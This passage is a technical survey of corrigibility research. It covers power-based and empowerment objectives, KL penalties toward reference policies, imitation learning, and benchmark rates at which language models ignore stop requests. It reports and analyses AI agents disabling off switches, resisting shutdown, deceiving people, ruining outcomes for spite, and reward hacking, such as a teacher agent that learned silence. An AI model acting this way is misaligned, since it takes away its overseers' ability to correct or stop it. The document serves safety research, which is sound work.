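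The measure has a related problem with shutdown. If there is only one opportunity to give an instruction, the agent waits for it, even if it already knows that people want it off, and shuts down if told to. But if its score is an average over many moments, shutting down early lowers that score by depriving people of a capable assistant at every later moment. The agent also treats people's later values as random, so evidence that they will still want it off makes no difference. Harms would therefore put most of the weight on the moment the agent believes is the present.

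The repaired reference is a stepwise inaction baseline for people's values, and like other such baselines it handles gradual effects poorly. An agent that shifts support for a view from 20% to 80% in one move has a similarity of 0.44. If the agent instead shifts support by a tenth of a percentage point per minute for ten hours, the similarity stays above 0.99999 every minute, because each comparison starts from values the agent has already changed. Predicting further ahead would catch slow manipulation but bring back the question of what people would do with an idle AI. Harms considered the repaired measure a starting point and warned against using it to train a powerful system.

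### The error in the subtracted term

The following year, Harms published a more serious flaw, which comes from the minus sign in the definition of power. To derive it, Harms assumes that people's actions fully reveal the values behind them and that the agent can bring about any outcome it likes. The outcome is then a function f with two inputs:

outcome = f(values people hold, values their action reveals)

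In the first average, people hold v′ but act on v. In the second, they hold v′ and also act on v′. Power is therefore

average of v(f(v′, v)) − average of v(f(v′, v′))

Harms had expected the agent to choose an obedient f, which gives people whatever their action shows they want. The second average uses v only to evaluate the outcome, so the agent can't aim specifically for outcomes that are bad according to v. But it can check whether the two inputs match. They always match in the second average, and in the first they match only if two random draws are the same. The agent can therefore obey when the inputs differ and ruin the world when they match.

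For example, suppose there are ten equally likely sets of values, each with a different favourite outcome. Each set assigns 1 to its favourite, 0 to the other nine favourites, and −1 to a ruined world.

If the agent is obedient, the first average is 1. For the second, the agent produces the favourite of v′, which is also the favourite of v one time in ten, so the average is 0.1. The power is therefore 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

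An agent that ruins the world whenever the inputs match gets 1 nine times in ten and −1 one time in ten in the first average, which comes to 0.8. The second average is −1, so the power is 0.8 − (−1) = 1.8, twice as much as with obedience.

In real life, people's actions usually reflect their values, so the inputs match. If Alice wants pizza and orders it, the agent ruins the world, but if she orders it by mistake, she gets pizza. The comparison with the null policy doesn't help, because it subtracts the same amount whatever the agent does. The similarity term doesn't help either, because the agent can ruin the world without changing what anyone values.

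The servants in the earlier example didn't reveal the flaw because none of them compared Alice's order with her preferences. Harms wrote that no other researcher who read the work seemed to have noticed the error either, though few had checked the mathematics.

### Two possible patches

Harms considers two ways to repair the formula. One removes the second average, leaving power as the average of v(f(v′, v)). The other keeps the second average but draws a third set of values, v*, for people to hold in it, so it becomes the average of v(f(v*, v′)). The two inputs to f then match no more often in the second average than in the first.

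We can test both with the ten sets of values. We also add a spiteful agent, which gives people the outcome they ask for in a form that scores −1 under all the other values.

| Agent | Original measure | Without the second average | With a third set of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Ruins the world when the inputs match | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Obeys spitefully | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

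Drawing a third set of values removes the reward for ruining the world but not for spite. The measure still subtracts v's rating of an outcome requested under other values, so the agent gains by making that outcome terrible for everyone else. Harms noticed this tendency when first proposing the measure and was unsure how much it mattered. It seems a serious problem if more than one person has to live with the result.

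Removing the second average eliminates both rewards but doesn't discourage spite. The penalty for ruining the world is also only as large as the chance that two randomly drawn sets of values match. With a million sets of values instead of ten, the destructive agent scores 0.999998 and the obedient one scores 1. A perfect maximiser would still obey, but a trained system might not detect the difference, even though the destructive agent fails in almost every real case.

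Harms had a different worry about this patch. If people's instructions are ambiguous, the agent does best by serving whichever values are most common in the fixed distribution. If most of those values favour gathering resources and influence, the agent might gather them until people clarify what they want. Harms concluded that the formula should be discarded except as a cautionary tale, but still considers corrigibility a better goal for an AI than trying to specify all human values.

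### Counting the goals people can reach

A more recent approach measures people's power without subtracting anything. Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI system whose only objective is to increase the number of goals people can reach. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they revise the measure and derive it from a set of axioms.

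For each possible goal g, C(g) is the probability that a person would reach g if they pursued it, with some discount for delay. The person's power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

If the person is certain to reach whichever of k goals they choose, I is log₂ k, so two reliable options give 1 bit. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. For example, a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, gives log₂(4 × (½)²), or 0 bits.

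The robot then combines the power of different people so that those with the least count most:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I)

The sum is over people. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½, so P is 0. If one of them loses that bit, that person's term becomes 1, and P falls below 0 however much power the other gains. P always rises when anyone's power rises, so the robot doesn't have the kind of incentive that ruined Harms's measure.

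The 2025 paper tested an early version in a gridworld where a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside. This shows that a robot can learn to be useful without knowing a person's goal, but the test included no off switch.

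Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. It disables both if it judges that people are too likely to use either one, or if its help gives them a great deal of power.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a person has y bits of power with the robot's help and x bits without it, and a working destroy button adds 1 bit while the robot exists. If the person destroys the robot immediately with probability q, a working button gives an average of (1 − q)(y + 1) + qx bits, compared with y if the robot disables it. The robot leaves the button working only if

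(1 − q)/q > y − x

The more useful the robot believes it is, the less willing it is to let people get rid of it. If its help is worth 9 bits, it will tolerate at most a 10% chance of destruction, and if its help is worth 99 bits, at most 1%.

This is a clear failure of corrigibility, but the robot could still satisfy non-obstruction, because people might be better off with it than without it for nearly every goal, even though they can't destroy it. Turner's reason for still wanting correction applies here, since people may want to destroy the robot precisely when it has overestimated how much it helps them. Heitzig and Potham are less troubled, because the robot refuses only when refusal increases people's power according to the measure. That defence depends on both the measure and the robot's model of the world being right.

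The model of human behaviour matters especially because the robot must predict what people would do to pursue each possible goal, though it doesn't need to know anyone's actual goal. In the 2025 version, the robot also assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make binding promises, not because it is realistic. They warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model in which people seem more powerful than they are.

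Unlike Harms's measure, this one has no term for changes in people's values. It counts all possible goals alike, so the robot gains nothing directly by changing a person's goal, but it also loses nothing. The robot might deceive people if false beliefs help them reach more goals. For instance, if distrust would keep people from cooperating, the robot could make each person believe that the others are more trustworthy than they are. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

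Heitzig and Potham also mention combining the measure with a baseline, by requiring that people's long-term power never fall below its level in the starting state while the robot pursues some other task. They warn that there may be no policy that meets this requirement, for example if people's power would decline whatever the robot did.

They also suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even trying to reduce people's power. This is meant to discourage the robot from making people dependent on it. It could also give the robot a reason to keep the destroy button working, since people would need the button if the robot failed. But the designer would have to choose this chance, and if it were too low, a robot that considered itself very helpful would still disable the button.

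## Reference policies learned from people or earlier models

A null action doesn't depend on what the situation requires, so at the red light it leaves the car rolling towards the pedestrian. A designer can write a better default by hand or train one on examples of ordinary behaviour. A policy trained on the behaviour of careful drivers will brake at red lights even if nobody wrote a rule about braking.

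If the stepwise baseline is the "dumber" trained policy that Turner suggested under Krakovna's forum post on baselines, AUP improves on that policy in cautious steps. Suppose the weaker policy starts driving, brakes at the light and continues once the road is clear, and the rollouts follow it too. Starting to drive incurs no penalty, because the prediction includes the braking. Stopping at the light also incurs none, but running it incurs λ, because it kills a pedestrian who would have lived under the reference policy. If G is the reward for arriving, stopping earns G and running the light earns G − λ, so any positive λ favours stopping, whereas no λ did with the null action as the reference.

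The result depends on the examples. If the weaker policy learned from drivers who ran the light, running it would carry no penalty. Similarly, the more often the learned policy disables an off switch, the larger λ must be, and if it disables the switch more than half the time, no λ works, as with random reference actions. A weak reference also lowers performance if the agent has to stay close to it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper, points out that such an agent comes near the best true reward only if the reference policy or the stated reward is already good.

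### Imitating a human operator

The most direct way to use a learned policy is to let it act. An imitation learner predicts what a person would do in each situation and does that. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and few would accept extinction if they had. An imitator that gained such control and accepted extinction would be imitating people badly, so training pushes against this behavior.

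*Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a forum post by David Krueger, raises the opposite worry, that a competent imitator has to reproduce something like human planning, and the planning process it learns might pursue goals of its own. In one version, the imitator learns "achieve this goal" instead of "achieve this goal as a person would" because the first is a simpler description of behaviour. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world could also tell human plans from optimal ones. The data would contain plenty of evidence of the difference, since no human plan has ever begun with taking over the world.

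They also consider a planner inside the imitator that behaves well in training so that it can act freely later. They think training would gradually remove it, because some other part of the network must already be computing what the person would do. The planner only approves that answer, which a constant could do equally well. They concede that this argument is not conclusive.

Even if an agent that imitates people would not cause extinction, it might not be corrigible. People who learn that someone is about to stop their work may argue, stall or quietly finish it first, and a faithful imitator would do the same. The designer has to find a person who accepts correction in the situations the agent will face, including being switched off, which no person has experienced.

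Imitation also limits ability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. Designers who want a more capable agent let it depart from the reference policy when the reward justifies it, but penalize the departure.

### The penalty used to train language models

Developers usually build a language model in stages. They first train it to predict text, then often train it on demonstrations, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward its answers receive. In the last stage, many of them add a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before. Let π₀(y) be the probability that this reference model gives to an output y, and π(y) the probability under the model in training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

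KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Training then aims to maximise

Σ π(y)R(y) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where R(y) is the reward and β sets the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best π. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a multiplier μ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

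R(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + μ = 0

Only R(y) and the two probabilities vary from one output to another, so

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + constant

Taking exponentials gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all outputs. Training multiplies each reference probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results. For any two outputs, Z cancels. As *GARDO* (2025) notes, the ratio of their probabilities is the reference ratio multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β).

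In the two-step button example, disabling the button is worth 10 and working is worth 7, a difference of 3. Suppose the reference model disables the button with probability q and otherwise works. The trained agent then disables it this often:

| Reference disables the button | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 4% | 17% | 80% |
| 0.1% of the time | 0.4% | 2% | 29% |
| 0.01% of the time | 0.04% | 0.2% | 4% |
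| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the trained agent to disable the button less than 1% of the time at β = 0.5, the reference must do so less than about once in 40,000 cases. The size of the rewards matters even more. If the second step gives a reward of 100 instead of 10, the difference in value is 48, and at β = 2 the agent disables the button 96% of the time even if the reference does so once in a billion cases. A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of the reference distribution is at most ten times as likely as the reference to disable the button, however large the rewards are. The KL penalty sets such a limit only if the designer bounds the rewards. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the general result that any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the reference as β shrinks.

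The method is attractive because of the case in the last row of the table. If the reference never disables the button, no reward can make the agent disable it, because the penalty makes the agent's probability of each action a multiple of the reference's, and any multiple of zero is zero. But *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, so does the best policy under the penalty. Language models give some probability to nearly every string of text, so in practice this protection does not apply to them.

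### When the reference is only a prediction of a trusted person

Suppose the operator would never disable the button, but the designer has only a model that predicts the operator. That model may give disabling a probability of 1% because it was trained on too little data to rule it out. At β = 0.5, the trained agent then has an 80% chance of disabling the button.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem arises because the KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. Training an imitator keeps KL(person‖imitator) small and the penalty keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small, but neither limits KL(agent‖person). If the person never takes a certain action while the imitator and the agent both take it one time in a thousand, the imitator can closely match the person and the agent can exactly match the imitator, yet KL(agent‖person)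 is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of the person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any model that fits the data, there is a slightly longer program that behaves the same way until some event that has never happened before, then pursues reward from then on. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so past data can't favour the ordinary one, and the imitator must keep giving some weight to the one that switches. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, that program has at least about a millionth of the ordinary one's weight.

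An agent can exploit this by waiting for the event and then acting as the longer program would. The length of the extra code limits the total penalty, however long the agent keeps collecting reward. More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They offer self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since these keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

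They also show that total variation distance can do worse than the KL penalty. It measures how much probability the agent has moved, regardless of the original probabilities. Under a 10% limit, the agent can disable the button 10% of the time even when the reference is a perfect copy of a person who never would. The KL penalty at least rules out actions to which the reference gives zero probability.

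To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and served as the reference for the teacher. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded to a small sentiment classifier. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens, or word fragments. They capped the agent's total KL divergence over the conversation at either 10 or 20 nats, units based on natural logarithms. In the button example, always disabling the button would give a KL divergence of 4.6 nats if the reference disables it 1% of the time.

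The agent learned to say nothing. An empty message usually drew an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reliable reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few messages. Once the transcript contained several silences, the reference model predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. A limit of 10 nats allows the agent to always do something that the reference model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data respond to their students with silence even that often.

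GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make silence rarer, although the divergence per token fell. A designer who monitors only the average divergence per token could therefore miss an agent using its budget at the start to change its behaviour permanently. The designer could likewise miss an agent disabling its off switch, which it needs to do only once.

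The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that the people who produced the data would avoid. It does not test whether the most rewarding behaviour will be simple, and the behaviour it produced was rude, not dangerous. The theorem also concerns an imitator that nobody can compute. It is still a good reason to distrust a learned reference in situations unlike its training data, such as when an agent has found a new way to avoid shutdown.

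### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al., 2021) proposes a more cautious reference policy. The imitator keeps a set of well-supported models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Where the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

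Suppose three models remain. They assign probabilities of 100%, 97% and 90% to working, and 0%, 1% and 5% to disabling the button. The cautious imitator works 90% of the time, asks for help the other 10%, and never disables the button. An ordinary imitator that weighted the three models equally would disable the button 2% of the time.

If the set contains the true model, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent's divergence from this reference is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. The designer can make the true model as likely as desired to stay in the set by lowering the bar for keeping models. With a lower bar, the models disagree more and the agent asks more questions, though it asks less and less often as it learns.

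*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) uses a related idea for an agent that seeks reward but defers to a human mentor when its worst-case estimates are bad. According to the paper, such an agent should do modestly better than its mentor, because people often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real.

Nobody has yet found a practical way to build the cautious imitator for large models. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models could share a mistake. The scheme also needs a person who is available to answer and who would leave the button alone. If those conditions are met, it suits corrigibility better than a plain KL penalty, because the imitator hands the decision back to a person when it is uncertain.

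### What recent training experiments add

A fixed reference can preserve good behaviour that further training would damage. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) studied models that start giving harmful answers on all kinds of subjects after training on bad examples from one field. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code or on subtly bad legal, medical or security advice, with and without a KL penalty towards the original model, and then asked it general questions.

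| Training data | Misaligned answers without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% |

The original model gave such answers 0.08% of the time, so the penalty prevented about nine tenths of the damage. Kaczér and colleagues state the assumption behind this result, which is that the original model is aligned.

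The penalty also blocked harmless learning. One task required the model to simplify algebra in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary training raised its score on the three altered versions from about zero to between 30% and 38%, but with the penalty it stayed at zero or 1%. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, but lowered its score on school mathematics by three percentage points. Mixing a few carefully chosen safe examples into the training data protected the model about as well as the penalty did, without preventing it from learning the algebra. The paper also cites work in which the bad behaviour came back after a little further training without the penalty.

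*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found a similar drawback in reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, a model exploited a flaw in its grader 49.8% of the time. A stronger KL penalty suppressed this, but mainly by keeping the model from changing much, and its accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

Partly for this reason, some developers have stopped using the KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models had one. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that recent projects often drop it for tasks that a program can check. They propose a replacement that steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the model's parameters change slightly, since the reward from exploits tends to be sensitive to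 such changes. In one test, a small model learned mathematics from the scores of a language model judge. Its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a safeguard, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the replacement. However, the replacement does not refer to any earlier behaviour, so it would not discourage the agent from ignoring a stop request if doing so earned high reward across a broad range of policies.

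They also test a method that keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference to the current model. In theory, i stages of this lead to the same policy as a single stage with β/i. In the button example, four stages at β = 2 amount to one at β = 0.5:

| Stage | Chance of disabling the button |
|---|---|
| Original reference | 1% |
| After the first stage | 4% |
| After the second | 17% |
| After the third | 48% |
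| After the fourth | 80% |

The agent stays fairly close to its reference at every stage, but each comparison starts from behaviour that training has already changed. The stepwise inaction baseline has the same weakness. However, on a summarising task, the resets raised one model's win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%, and lowering β alone did not match that.

The original reference policy also depends on the text it was trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that contained different amounts of discussion about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. A reference model of this kind imitates everyone who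 wrote its training text, including people who wrote stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

### How often present models ignore a request to stop

A developer who uses a current model as the reference needs to know how often that model fails to stop. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad discusses, thirteen models ran a command to get each new mathematics problem, until they received a notice that running it again would shut them down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, kept going about nine times in ten.

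These rates depended heavily on the prompt. When it told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell further, to 67%, when the prompt added that this applied even if the task remained unfinished, and to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction. Thorstad cautions that this was a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. The results also mean that a reference model has no single q, since the same model can be a terrible reference under one prompt and a good one under another.

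For their October 2026 tests of newer models, Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections of software work, cut each record off at ten points, and inserted one of six requests to stop, such as a direct order, a cancelled task or a warning about the budget. For terminal tasks, the table shows how each model responded with and without a way to check the sender's signature, and how many planted fake requests it wrongly obeyed:

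| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Failure rates also varied with wording and timing. In sessions from real developers, Qwen failed to stop after 18.2% of direct orders, compared with 6.1% overall. On software repairs, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6% near the start of the record to 6.1% near the end. Some models responded to a budget warning by working faster. Without the signature check, 77% of failures were silent, meaning the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. In the developer sessions, 61% of failures came after the model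 confirmed that the request was genuine.

These rates are low for most models, but further training can magnify them. Suppose β is 1 and ignoring a request brings 3 more reward than stopping, because the agent gets to finish its task. A reference that ignores 0.3% of requests then yields an agent that ignores 6%, and one that ignores 11.7% yields an agent that ignores 73%. Four of the seven models never failed in the developer sessions, with about 3,000 trials each. Even if those trials were independent, zero failures would be compatible with a true rate of 0.1%, which becomes 29% at β = 0.5. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, since real training runs have other rewards and never reach the exact optimum. They do show that approving a model as a reference may require a far larger test than approving it for use.

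The tests did not cover tampering in advance, and they gave the models only the goals in the prompt. Two other language models reviewed the records and rated most of the benchmark trials as very likely to be tests. The models being tested may have noticed this too. The developer sessions looked more natural.

### What the reference must already contain

If ignoring or disabling the switch is worth g more than leaving it alone, training with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the reference policy's odds of doing so by exp(g/β). A learned reference therefore passes on corrigibility when those odds remain small after the multiplication in every situation the agent can reach, and when the developer keeps the same reference throughout training. Under those conditions, the method has an advantage over penalties on attainable value, since the designer does not have to define the switch, predict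 when a shutdown might come or choose a null action. The reference behaviour already reflects all of this.

The penalty doesn't create that behaviour, and it also preserves the reference's faults. Suppose a developer starts from a model that ignores 23% of requests to stop, then trains it with a reward that is 3 higher for stopping than for carrying on. With a penalty weight of β = 2, the trained model still ignores 6%. A developer might choose a heavier penalty for safety, but that would leave more of the fault in place.

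The hardest condition to check is that the reference will be corrigible in new situations. A developer can measure how a model responds to requests like those in the tests, but Cohen and colleagues' argument applies to events that no dataset contains. A developer who relies on the reference in those cases is assuming that it will be corrigible.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* recommends making obedience depend on a small, verified component rather than on everything a system has learned. In its example, a system infers what a person values from that person's orders, but there is a 10% chance that its reward function contains a sign error. A system with the error ignores the order to shut down, and the possible loss of 50 makes the person's expected gain negative. If the verified component carries out the order regardless of what the system has learned, the expected gain is 0.9. But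 a faulty system that can predict the order still has a reason to avoid situations where the person can give it.
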